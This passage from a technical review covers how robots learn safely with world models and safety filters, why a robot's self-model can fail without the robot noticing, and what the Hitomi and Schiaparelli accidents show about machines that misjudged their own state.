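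As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, try to limit harm during training. They train several latent models and use ensemble disagreement, the spread between the models' predictions, as a sign of missing knowledge. The planner adds a penalty for disagreement to the predicted cost:

$$\hat c_t+\lambda\,\sigma_t\qquad\text{summed over the run must stay within the limit}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the robot is. In the first phase of training, disagreement also earns a reward. The robot therefore looks for situations it can't yet predict, but only with policies that pass the cautious cost check. In the second phase it turns to its task.

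In a small test with Gaussian processes and a simulated pendulum, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties during learning, but a version that used only the average prediction did. With camera images and neural networks, the safety requirement is looser. An untrained network can't judge danger, so the robot first gets a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which harm carries no penalty. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would spend more than five hours unprotected.

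After the warm-up, a full run of 5 million steps has 4,800 episodes left, each with 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. A robot could therefore incur a total cost of 120,000 in those episodes without ever exceeding the limit. ActSafe mostly stayed within the limit and exceeded it far less often than earlier methods. It also reduced collisions and falls for a simulated humanoid walking through a field of poles, although the humanoid started with a ready-made walking controller.

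As and colleagues found that the faster version of SafeDreamer generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues reported. The tests used different cost limits (25 and 2), and As and colleagues added the warm-up and fixed how often each method updated its networks. Each team found its own method the safest, so small differences on this benchmark are weak evidence for choosing which method to put on a robot. Neither team tested its method on a physical robot.

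### Learning which movements lead to a spill

It is much harder for engineers to write a formula for spilling sweets from an open bag than for a collision. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) let a robot learn such failures from images. People label the images in which a failure has already happened, and a network learns a score $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures.

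This score alone comes too late, because it turns negative once the sweets are on the table. The safety filter therefore uses a second quantity, the safety value:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the lowest score the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose the robot has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. Nothing has fallen out yet, so the score is 0.6, but every possible next action leads to a value of −0.4 or lower. The safety value is already −0.4. The filter checks the value predicted for each proposed action, and if it is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

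In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During a clumsy attempt, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the other blocks began to tip, while the score didn't turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen.

A gap in the robot's experience of its own movements can distort the filter. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on a simulated car that had only driven straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a state as unsafe if the car would have to turn right to avoid the obstacle. The car could turn right, but its implicit self-model didn't include this, which in this case made the robot too cautious.

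For the hardware test, an arm with two cameras handled an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 careful grasps and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. The researchers then ran a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out.

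Chance is unlikely to explain this improvement, but with so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The filter didn't hinder a better policy, which lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

A filter can also prevent spills by never letting the robot lift the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) repeats the Skittles task with a newer filter and counts spills, stalls and successful lifts separately, which makes such excessive caution visible.

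Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on other bags by replaying a movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black, but not with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. They suggest that the encoder recognized the M&Ms as another bag of sweets, but the network that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves, so it couldn't reliably predict how the M&Ms would move.

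### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

World models can make confident predictions about situations they have never encountered. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump straight to a safe place, so a filter based on that prediction would allow the drive.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore count unfamiliar predictions as failures too. Five small networks predict the next latent state, and the software measures their disagreement $u$, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects anyway. The new score is

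$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest disagreement the filter accepts and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. Suppose a state looks safe, with $\ell$ = 0.5, but the disagreement is 1.3 and the limit is 1.0. With $\kappa$ = 1, the new score is −0.3. The filter therefore steers the robot away from this state as if it were a known failure.

The limit comes from conformal prediction, the method Zhou and colleagues used for their safety margin. In the hardware test, the researchers took 30 recordings held out of training and found, for each one, the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stayed below. They set the limit to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. This limit rarely flags familiar movements by mistake, but it gives no guarantee about how many dangerous, unfamiliar movements the filter will catch.

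The researchers tested the method with an arm that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. The training data included 480 successes and 90 failures. They then replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the older filter and in 8% with the new one. The older filter did much worse here than with the Skittles, even after the researchers had made it more cautious. Every replayed movement would have failed without a filter, so the test can't measure how often the filter would stop a harmless one.

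A simulated task with 1,000 starting positions does show the price of caution. A robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and missing knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and all disagreement, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

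The last two rows show why missing knowledge is worth separating from randomness. Reacting to both prevented slightly more failures but left more than three times as many tasks unfinished.

If even the fallback action would have an unfamiliar result, the software stops the robot and can ask a person for help. Stopping suits an arm at a table but not a humanoid in mid-step. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can still be wrong in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that partly addresses this problem by becoming more cautious after its recent predictions were wrong.

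A filter cannot use information that the encoder has discarded or the sensors never measured. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter tuned to accept few failures will then block safe actions too. Suppose a robot lifts closed boxes, some empty and some containing a 5 kg part. The boxes look the same, so a filter that uses only images must either forbid fast movements with every box or allow them even with the heavy ones. Measuring the torque in the robot's joints would distinguish the boxes as soon as the robot lifted one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines the same problem by comparing filters that use only a colour camera with filters that also use infrared images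 or touch.

### Where the harm goes

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a simulated racing car spent about 50,000 steps on the grass when it learned by direct trial and error. Four methods that trained the car entirely inside a learned world model had no unsafe steps. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. These networks practise inside a world model that generates video, so trial runs can't damage a real robot.

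Training inside a model has no unsafe steps, since the robot doesn't move. But somebody first has to collect data for the model, and Nakamura and colleagues say that this must include some unsafe data, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict. Their arm spilled sweets in 150 recordings so that it could later avoid spilling them. This is acceptable with sweets and wooden blocks, but it wouldn't be if the failure were a blow to someone's head. Data about such failures would have to come from dummies or simulation.

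### What studies of physical learning count

*DayDreamer* (2022) showed that a latent world model can make learning on physical robots practical. Four robots learned from scratch without a simulator, including a four-legged robot that learned to stand up and walk in about an hour. The main results describe how quickly and how well the robots learned, but not how often they fell or hit something.

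Newer work also lacks a count of harm. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained their models on videos of people. When a robot fails, the software proposes several corrections, predicts their results and adds the best one to the training data. Across seven tasks with a mobile robot and a fixed arm, the success rate rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. But success rates don't show whether a robot that failed to take a drink from a microwave missed the drink or dropped it on the floor.

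Other studies count how often a person has to take over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) tests one arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, and counts the steps under human control. This is a good measure of human work but a poor substitute for counting harm. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned, and they tended to step in when its progress stalled. A robot that stalls above a cup might therefore get more interventions than one that knocks the cup over.

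*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a world model for a robot hand to predict when a person would take over, and uses that prediction as a warning of risk. If people mostly take over because the robot is stuck, the model may learn to predict delay instead of danger. Recording the supervisor's reason for each takeover would help distinguish delay from danger.

People can't always take over quickly enough to prevent harm. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid learns with two people standing by. Before one of them can take control, that person has to match the robot's posture as closely as possible, and the other then switches the robot to human control. This process can correct a clumsy grasp, but it would be too slow to stop a fall.

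*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a second robot to supervise a humanoid as it learns. The second robot supports the humanoid, detects failures and resets it. This reduces falls and human work, but the second robot isn't strong enough to hold a full-size humanoid, whose falls would do the most damage.

The studies measured such different things that their safety is hard to compare:

| Study | Robot | What the researchers counted |
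|---|---|---|
| Koos and colleagues | Damaged six-legged robot | In the worst case, it tipped over in about half of 25 tests |
| Vignola and colleagues | Remote-controlled car | It stayed within its cost limit in all three runs |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Arm with a bag of sweets | 150 training recordings with spills, then 4 spills in 15 runs |
| Seo and colleagues | Arm with a block tower | 90 failures in the training data, then 4 collapses in 50 replays |
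| *UniIntervene++* | Arm with five tasks | Steps under human control |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Mobile robot and fixed arm | Successful attempts |

A better record would include the hours of movement, every fall, collision and dropped object, and the number of times a person prevented one. Without that last number, a robot with an attentive supervisor would look safer than it is.

### Training in simulation instead

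The main alternative is to train a policy in a physics simulator and then move it to the robot. Kumar and colleagues used 1.2 billion simulated steps for their four-legged robot. At 100 steps a second, a physical robot would have needed 139 days of nonstop walking, and it would have fallen often while learning. Simulation also let Meng and colleagues record tens of thousands of disturbances without damaging a humanoid.

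Training in simulation moves nearly all of the exploration out of the physical world, but the policy's quality is then limited by how accurately the simulation models the robot's body. Kumar and colleagues' policy, for example, was never trained with a dead motor. To imitate the move to a real robot, As and colleagues trained ActSafe in one simulation and then tested it in a second with different motor gearing and friction. Without the penalty for disagreement and its cautious method for enforcing the cost limit, ActSafe sometimes exceeded that limit after the change. With the penalty, it was safer but sometimes did worse on the task.

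Fingers, soft materials and liquids are harder to simulate. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* notes that small differences in finger timing or the start of a slip can determine whether a grasp works, and that a policy trained in simulation still has to adapt to a new hand on the real robot. Nakamura and colleagues learned from real recordings because they consider current simulators inadequate for complex interactions such as those with liquids.

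For walking, balancing and falling, the evidence favours learning in simulation, because the robot's body is mostly rigid and well known, learning takes a very large number of attempts, and each physical fall is expensive. Short trials on the real robot can then correct the simulator's errors. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot did this after it was damaged, using about eight tests.

For handling bags, towels and stacks of objects, learning from real recordings and adding a latent safety filter looks more promising, if the failures needed for training do little damage. Both judgements rest on separate experiments, because none of these studies tested the two approaches on the same physical robot and counted all the harm.

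Neither approach is ready to be the only protection for a person. In the best hardware result for a latent filter, 8% of the movements that would have failed without the filter still failed with it. The limits on speed and force described earlier don't depend on whether a network was trained on similar situations. A robot near people therefore needs those limits underneath any learned filter, together with an accurate figure for the mass it is carrying.

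## Why does a self-model go wrong without the robot noticing?

A robot often checks a plan with the same model that produced it, so the check can miss errors in the model. This happened with the three bad paths in Chen and colleagues' arm experiment. Unnoticed errors have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### The plan that looks safest

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans, each with a true 5% risk of hitting something. Its model estimates each risk with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the robot picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 such errors typically lies about 2.5 standard errors below zero, so the chosen plan appears to have a risk of

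5% − 2.5 × 2% = 0%.

The chosen plan's true risk is still 5%. The model's estimates are right on average over all 100 plans, but picking the plan with the lowest estimate introduces a bias, which grows with the number of plans compared. With only 10 plans, the lowest estimate would be about 2%.

Choosing the plan that looks safest does help a little if the plans differ in true risk. If their true risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the chosen plan has a true risk of 3.9% on average, but it still appears to have almost none.

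Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in planners that use latent world models. In one simulated task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 series of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores, sampled new ones like them, and repeated the process. When the researchers carried out the current plan after each round, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, although the predicted scores kept improving.

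The failures came from an error in how the model represented the agent's own movement. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of command, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model therefore predicted half the actual movement for each command, yet its score on the usual accuracy test looked normal. The planner chose commands that looked good only because of this error. Its predicted cost gave no warning, because it was about as low for failing plans as for successful ones.

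Only some planners have this problem. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the planner ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved at some point in the search. In the other six, it failed at most 8% of them.

Tian and colleagues also compared remedies on the two-room task:

| Remedy | Success | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| Keep commands within the range of the training data | 52% | Lowered success on two other tasks |
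| Stop the search early | 56% | Someone has to find the right moment to stop |
| Penalize ensemble disagreement | 61% | Four more models to train |
| Check predicted movements against commands | 76% | Can hurt planners that had little trouble |
| Correct the training data | 82% | Someone has to discover the error |

The check in the fifth row uses a small extra network to estimate the total command that would have led from one predicted state to the next. If this estimate differs from the planned command, the plan gets a penalty. The check added only 0.2% to planning time on this task, but it lowered success from 67% to 52% for one planner that had rarely lost solved problems.

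A penalty for uncertainty can also make a robot reject safe plans. In the example with 100 plans, adding two standard errors to every estimate would raise the chosen plan's apparent risk from 0% to 4%, so a robot with a limit of 1% would rightly reject it. But the robot would also reject a harmless plan that the model had correctly estimated at 0%.

Better search can't correct a model that is wrong about contact. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted a cube would stick to a robot's arm even when the grasp had missed it. Retraining on the failed attempts greatly reduced these errors, but this method requires the robot to fail first. Retraining another model this way raised success on the harder version of the task from 67% to 85%.

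*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that some exploitable error will nearly always remain. A model is exploitable in this sense if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, the paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when policies can vary continuously, unless the model ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same. The proof doesn't show how much harm a wrong ranking causes. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen tolerance, but a robot that plans only a short way ahead can't foresee a motor overheating ten minutes later.

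### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Engineers usually judge a learned model by how well it predicts recorded movements. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this score can miss a serious fault. They took a model used to control a simulated cart with a pole on it and searched for small changes to its last layer that would worsen control without lowering the prediction score. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. The original and altered models led to similar commands except at one moment, when a small difference greatly affected the outcome.

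That was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers also trained 1,000 models of the cart and found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy over the whole range of states. Tian and colleagues came across a similar case without looking for one. An adjustment to a released model cut its prediction error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that the planner then lost rose from 7% to 10%.

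Accuracy still helps in general. In *ε-WM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models with the same planner on a simulated runner with failing joints. The more accurate models tended to earn higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But high average accuracy isn't evidence that a model is right in the few states where a mistake would hurt someone.

Lambert and colleagues gave states near the best path more weight in training. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models trained only on states very close to that path did worse, because they failed when the cart strayed from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies and still describes the best way to train such a model as an open question.

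### Models that agree and are all wrong

A robot could check the chosen plan with a second model. In the example with 100 plans, a second estimate with independent errors would fall below 1% only about 2% of the time, so it would usually reveal the risk. But the members of an ensemble rarely have independent errors. If $y$ is the true value, member $i$ predicts

$$\hat y_i = y + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own. Disagreement depends only on the $e_i$. Suppose five networks learned an arm's reach while its gripper was empty, and they now predict between 0.699 and 0.701 m. If the gripper holds the 15 cm tool from the earlier example, they disagree by 2 mm and are all wrong by about 15 cm.

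Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three networks that predicted how a simulated pusher would move a T-shaped block. The networks shared an image encoder, a design and a source of data. The researchers changed the physics partway through a run and compared the results with an identical run without the change:

| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Ensemble disagreement | Mismatch with the next image |
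|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell while the error nearly tripled. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of normal ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

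The networks received three consecutive images but made almost no use of the block's movement between them. When the researchers replaced the two older images with copies of the newest, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent. During training, the block had moved only when something pushed it, and friction had never varied, so using the block's motion would have improved the predictions little. Since all three networks had this same flaw, adding more of the same kind would not help.

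These results are consistent with the success of Seo and colleagues' filter with the block tower. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs, such as a movement the robot has never made. But a slippery floor may look ordinary and the robot's commands may be familiar, so only the outcome is new. The evidence comes from one task, and Khan and Šiljak trained their networks far less than the original model had been trained.

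Disagreement also predicts error better for the next step than for a long plan. In familiar conditions, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.56 one step ahead but only 0.22 by 15 steps. It was 0.425 for the 2006 robot's self-models. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 for actions like those in the task. For random actions, the correlation was only 0.03 and statistically inconclusive.

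In some models, long predictions drift back towards familiar situations. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, started a world model of the type used in DreamerV3 from unusual states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal, even as the true error kept growing. The model also predicted more reward than the robot would have received. Khan and Šiljak found no such drift in their type of model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps.

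The last column of the table shows a better signal, the difference between the prediction and what the sensors then record. It rose after all three changes, but like Zhou and colleagues' adaptive margin, it responds only after a prediction has been wrong.

### An old model of a changed body

A self-model can be accurate when the robot leaves the factory and wrong a year later. *Deep Predictive Model Learning with Parametric Bias* (2024) imitated the ageing of a plastic arm by offsetting all its joints by 2°. In an arm with a reach of 0.70 m, a 2° error in the shoulder alone would move the hand by 0.70 × sin 2° = 2.4 cm, but the joint sensor would still report the angle that the controller had commanded. The paper's software recognized the offset from the arm's own movements and distinguished it from a 10 mm shift of the camera.

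Cameras can't show a hidden load or a weak joint either. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, tested five ready-made robot policies in simulation under 11 physical changes, such as a hidden load of 35 N, the weight of about 3.6 kg. The policies planned as if nothing had changed and succeeded in only 27.8% of attempts. The researchers then added software that corrects the commands without changing the policy:

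1. The robot carries out a short series of commands.
2. A network trained on the unchanged robot estimates which commands would have produced the observed motion. If the robot moved half as far as it should have, the estimate is half the command it sent.
3. The software compares three explanations: the body has not changed, it scales or shifts every command, or its response depends on its state, as when it picks up a load.
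4. It gives more weight to explanations that predict new movements well, and adjusts the next commands accordingly.

Success rose to 62.9%. Keeping "nothing has changed" as one of the explanations helps prevent the software from correcting for random noise. The software needed four to six series of commands to find the true strength of the response, so the robot still made its first movements with the wrong self-model.

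Physical legged robots show the same problem. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that a walking policy failed all five trials with an extra 15 kg and all five on an oily sheet. After adaptation, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the extra weight and 100% on the oily sheet, but adapting required about 30 minutes of real movement data for each condition. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot that did not adapt typically fell soon after someone placed 5 kg on its back as it walked.

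People often enter an industrial arm's payload by hand. *The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025) found that leaving out a robot hand of less than 1 kg made the torque predictions of an arm rated for 10 kg less accurate. The arm reports an error in these predictions only when it is large enough to trigger a stop. Universal Robots, which makes such arms, lists a wrong payload mass or centre of gravity as the likely cause of the stop in its error message *CODE 162*. The company classes resetting such warnings without fixing the cause as misuse that could lead to injury.

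A periodic self-test can find some of these smaller errors. Universal Robots' *Freedrive* instructions tell the user to pull the arm out horizontally, let go and check that it stays there. In this mode the brakes are off, and the motors hold the arm up with the torque that the self-model calculates. In *Change Freedrive resistance*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that the arm sinks if the payload setting is too low and rises if it is too high. The test briefly takes the robot out of production, friction in the joints can hide a small error, and the result doesn't cover a part that the robot picks up later.

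### Is it the body or the surroundings?

The cause of an unexpected force can be hard to find because, as with the contact residual described earlier, a wrong setting and a person's hand could produce the same reading. Another Universal Robots message, *C156 Wrong payload or mounting detected*, continues "or something is pushing the robot".

*Mass Estimation in Manipulation Tasks of Domestic Service Robots* (2020) shows how an error in the self-model becomes an error about the world. When the researchers set the masses of a simulated arm's links 20% too low, the software overestimated the weight of the object in the gripper. The forearm in the earlier example has a mass of 2 kg, with its centre of mass 0.2 m from the elbow. If the self-model gives its mass as 1.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg produces an unexplained torque of 0.78 N·m. If the software attributes this torque to an object 0.5 m from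 the elbow, it calculates that the empty gripper is holding 160 g.

The reverse mistake can be more dangerous. If a person leans on the gripper with 49 N and the software records a 5 kg load, the motors push up with an extra 49 N. When the person lets go, an arm with an effective mass of 7 kg would initially accelerate upwards at about 7 m/s².

The duration of a force is one clue to whether it comes from a bump or a lasting change, such as a new payload. The model in *ε-WM* has a fast memory that loses a fifth of its content at every step and a slow memory that doesn't fade. A bump mainly changes the fast memory, while a new payload also builds up in the slow one. In the four steps after a lasting change, the slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far as in the four steps before, but it moved no farther after a bump. If a model adapts at only one speed, making it less likely to miss lasting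 changes also makes it more likely to learn from passing ones. But a person can lean on the robot's arm for a minute, so duration alone can't show whether a change is lasting.

A test movement in free space can. If the cameras show that nothing is touching the arm, the contact residual should be close to zero, as *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) notes. A larger residual points to an error in the self-model. The robot can then narrow the cause down by repeating a slow movement in both directions, first with whatever it is holding and then with an empty gripper:

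| Cause of the extra torque | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| A person or an obstacle | It disappears in free space |
| An unrecorded load | It remains until the gripper is empty |
| More friction in a joint | It reverses when the joint reverses |
| A wrong link mass | It remains with an empty gripper and changes with the arm's pose |

The pose matters because gravity exerts the most torque when the forearm is level. A 5 kg load half a metre from the elbow produces 24.5 N·m of torque at the elbow when the forearm is level, 12.3 N·m when it points 60° above horizontal, and none when it is vertical.

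This test takes time and space, and the robot must be able to put its load down safely. A walking robot can't leave the floor, but it can lift one leg at a time and move it in the air. That would reveal a stiff knee, but not a foot that has lost its grip or a floor that has become slippery.

An independent sensor can sometimes separate the causes without interrupting the robot's work. *Simultaneous Contact and Aerodynamic Force Estimation (s-CAFE) for Aerial Robots* (2018) covers flying robots, for which a gust and a collision can both appear as an outside force. The software estimates wind speed from the power the motors draw, which is measured separately from the outside force. This requires an accurate model of how motor power relates to wind speed, and that model can also go out of date.

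### When the senses degrade

A robot that learns its shape from a camera depends on clear images. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra tested the single-camera method of Hu and colleagues on the original images and on 12,000 new ones of a 3D-printed arm. They added blur, random black and white pixels, or the fine grain that electronic noise produces. Each raised the error in the predicted shape to three to five times its normal level.

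They then filtered the images with a different filter for each kind of noise, which brought the original method's error down to between 0.0061 and 0.0064, close to its level without noise. Looking up the nearest training example gave an error of 0.010, so a threefold rise would make the learned self-model less accurate than this simple lookup. According to the abstract, noise also affects planning and damage recovery, but the results contain no figures for either.

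Cluttered backgrounds caused a separate problem. The original method finds the robot by its colour, and the researchers compared it with a network trained to recognize the robot. The table shows the overlap between each method's outline and the true one, where 1 is perfect:

| Background | By colour | By trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful leaves | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Grey pigeons | 0.15 | 0.67 |
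| Black pigeons | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Even the better outlines are far from perfect, and the earlier humanoid experiment showed that incorrect outlines can add parts of another body to the self-model.

These errors can stay hidden because the robot may use the same camera to learn its shape and to check it. If a dirty lens blurs every image, a self-model with a blurred edge will match those images. Filters help only if the designers know what kind of noise to expect, and *Robust Visual Embodiment* warns that a standard filter can also distort the outline of a limb.

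The robot could test its model of its shape without the camera by touching a known point with its hand. Suppose a camera check and a touch check each miss 10% of errors. Together they would miss 1% if their failures are unrelated. If both rely on the same faulty joint sensor, they could still miss up to 10%.

### Slower motion

Each of these checks can fail, but moving more slowly gives some protection even when the robot hasn't identified the fault. The *UR3/CB3* manual warns that the energy of a collision is much higher at high speed and with a heavy payload. In the spring model described earlier, halving the speed halves the force and cuts the energy to a quarter.

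In the earlier example, an unrecorded 5 kg load put the arm 25% over the force limit. Reducing the speed of every movement by 20% would have brought the force down to the limit even if nobody noticed the wrong payload. But the movements would all have taken 25% longer, including the ones that were already safe. A robot can reduce this delay by slowing down only when a residual is higher than usual or two sensors disagree, but then it again depends on detecting that something is wrong.

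Moving more slowly doesn't protect every robot or prevent every kind of harm. A motor that holds a heavy object for longer produces more heat in total, and a humanoid that has started to tip over may need a quick step to stay upright.

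## What have accidents shown about machines that misjudged their own state?

Between 2016 and 2024, a satellite broke apart, a Mars lander and two delivery drones crashed, and a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street. In each case, the software misjudged the machine's state and responded in a way that would have been reasonable if its estimate had been right.

We can't tell from these accidents how common such errors are. Investigators concentrate on severe cases, and no one has a count of the times a cross-check caught the same error. Cruise (2024), the robotaxi's operator, reported to a California regulator that the accident was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving by its cars. One injury over that distance is compatible with a true injury rate anywhere from about one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

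Most of these machines also used estimators that engineers had written, rather than learned self-models. This made the accidents easier to explain, because investigators could identify the wrong value, such as a height below ground. An implicit self-model might contain the same error without storing it as a value that investigators could read.

### A satellite that countered a rotation it didn't have

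Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, broke apart in March 2016 while engineers were still testing it in orbit. Japan's space agency, JAXA, published its investigation in the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

The satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes, whose readings drift. Its star trackers, cameras that work out orientation from the positions of stars, were supposed to correct the drift. Spaceflight101's *Chain of onboard Failures responsible for sending Hitomi Observatory into Deathly Tumble* explains that the star trackers failed to supply the data for correcting a large error, and the roll reading stuck at 21.7° per hour. That is slower than the hour hand of a clock. If $b$ is the error, then

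$$\omega_{\text{reading}}=\omega_{\text{true}}+b$$

The control system turned the satellite until the reading was zero, which happens when $\omega_{\text{true}}=-b$. The satellite was then rotating at 21.7° per hour in the opposite direction, although its software calculated that it was stationary.

The star trackers could have revealed this, but the software rejected their data. According to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan's Hitomi Observatory*, the designers wanted to keep occasional star-tracker noise out of the estimate and considered the gyroscopes accurate enough. To avoid unnecessary interruptions, they also left out an automatic switch to safe mode if the software kept rejecting the data for a long time. Ground controllers were supposed to watch for the problem instead. Hitomi sent clear signs of it during three passes over ground stations,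 at 20:49, 22:31 and 0:52 UTC. At 21.7° per hour, the satellite would have turned about 88° between the first pass and the third.

Sensors that detect the Sun could also have contradicted the estimate. The Register (2016) reports that the designers chose not to use data from these sensors because their narrow 20° field of view might have caused false alarms.

Hitomi steered with reaction wheels, which turn a satellite one way by spinning faster the other way. As the wheels neared their maximum speed, the satellite entered safe mode and switched to its thrusters. Spaceflight101's *Japanese Hitomi X-Ray Observatory declared Lost, Post-Mortem Investigation begins* notes that safe mode would normally have stopped this slow rotation without difficulty.

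The Japanese astronomy satellite Hitomi had extended a 6 m structure that held some of its instruments, which moved its centre of mass. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that controllers sent new thruster settings on 28 February to allow for this, but the settings didn't properly account for the extended structure. When the thrusters fired, they made the satellite spin faster until pieces broke off.

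If a controller has the wrong position for the centre of mass, it can speed up a spin while trying to slow it. In a simplified example, a 3 N thruster pushes sideways 0.2 m behind the centre of mass, producing a torque of 0.6 N·m. If the centre of mass moves back by 0.4 m, the thruster is now 0.2 m in front of it and produces the same torque in the opposite direction. A controller still using the old position would fire the thruster to slow the spin, measure a faster spin and fire again.

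Hitomi therefore had two separate errors, one in its estimated rotation and one in its self-model. The second error caused damage about four weeks after the settings were uploaded, when the satellite's emergency mode relied on them. According to The Register, there was no operational plan for changing the settings after the structure extended, and the company that changed them did not share the technical details with JAXA. Testing the thrusters with the structure extended could have exposed the mistake while the reaction wheels could still stop the spin.

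JAXA's report includes reforms for later missions, and the agency launched a replacement satellite, XRISM, in 2023.

### A lander with a height below ground

In October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli was descending to Mars under its parachute when its software calculated that the lander was underground. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, it then released its parachute too early, fired its braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and turned on the systems meant for use after landing. It was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

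The error began with a sensor that measures rotation. As the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that the sensor saturated, meaning it reached the top of its range. Software tracks orientation by adding up rotation over time, so a reading stuck at its maximum leads to a large error. If the sensor reports 150° per second for a full second while the lander swings out and back to where it started, the software's estimate of the orientation is off by 150°.

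The radar worked as intended, but it measures distance along its beam. To get a height $h$ from a distance $r$, the software needs the angle $\theta$ between the beam and the vertical:

$$h=r\cos\theta$$

If the estimated angle is more than 90°, the cosine is negative, so even a perfect radar reading gives a height below ground.

The lander's software then shut down the engines too early. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the software shut them down when the lander's potential energy, which depends on height, was below a limit. This rule is sensible just above the ground, where the remaining fall would do no harm. But because the estimated height was negative, the calculated potential energy was also negative and so immediately below the limit. The lander fell freely for 34 seconds.

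The software could have detected this error without a second instrument, because a lander on a parachute cannot be below the surface. It could have rejected the value as impossible and checked it against the last plausible height. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the investigators thought that with other checks the lander could still have landed safely after the sensor error.

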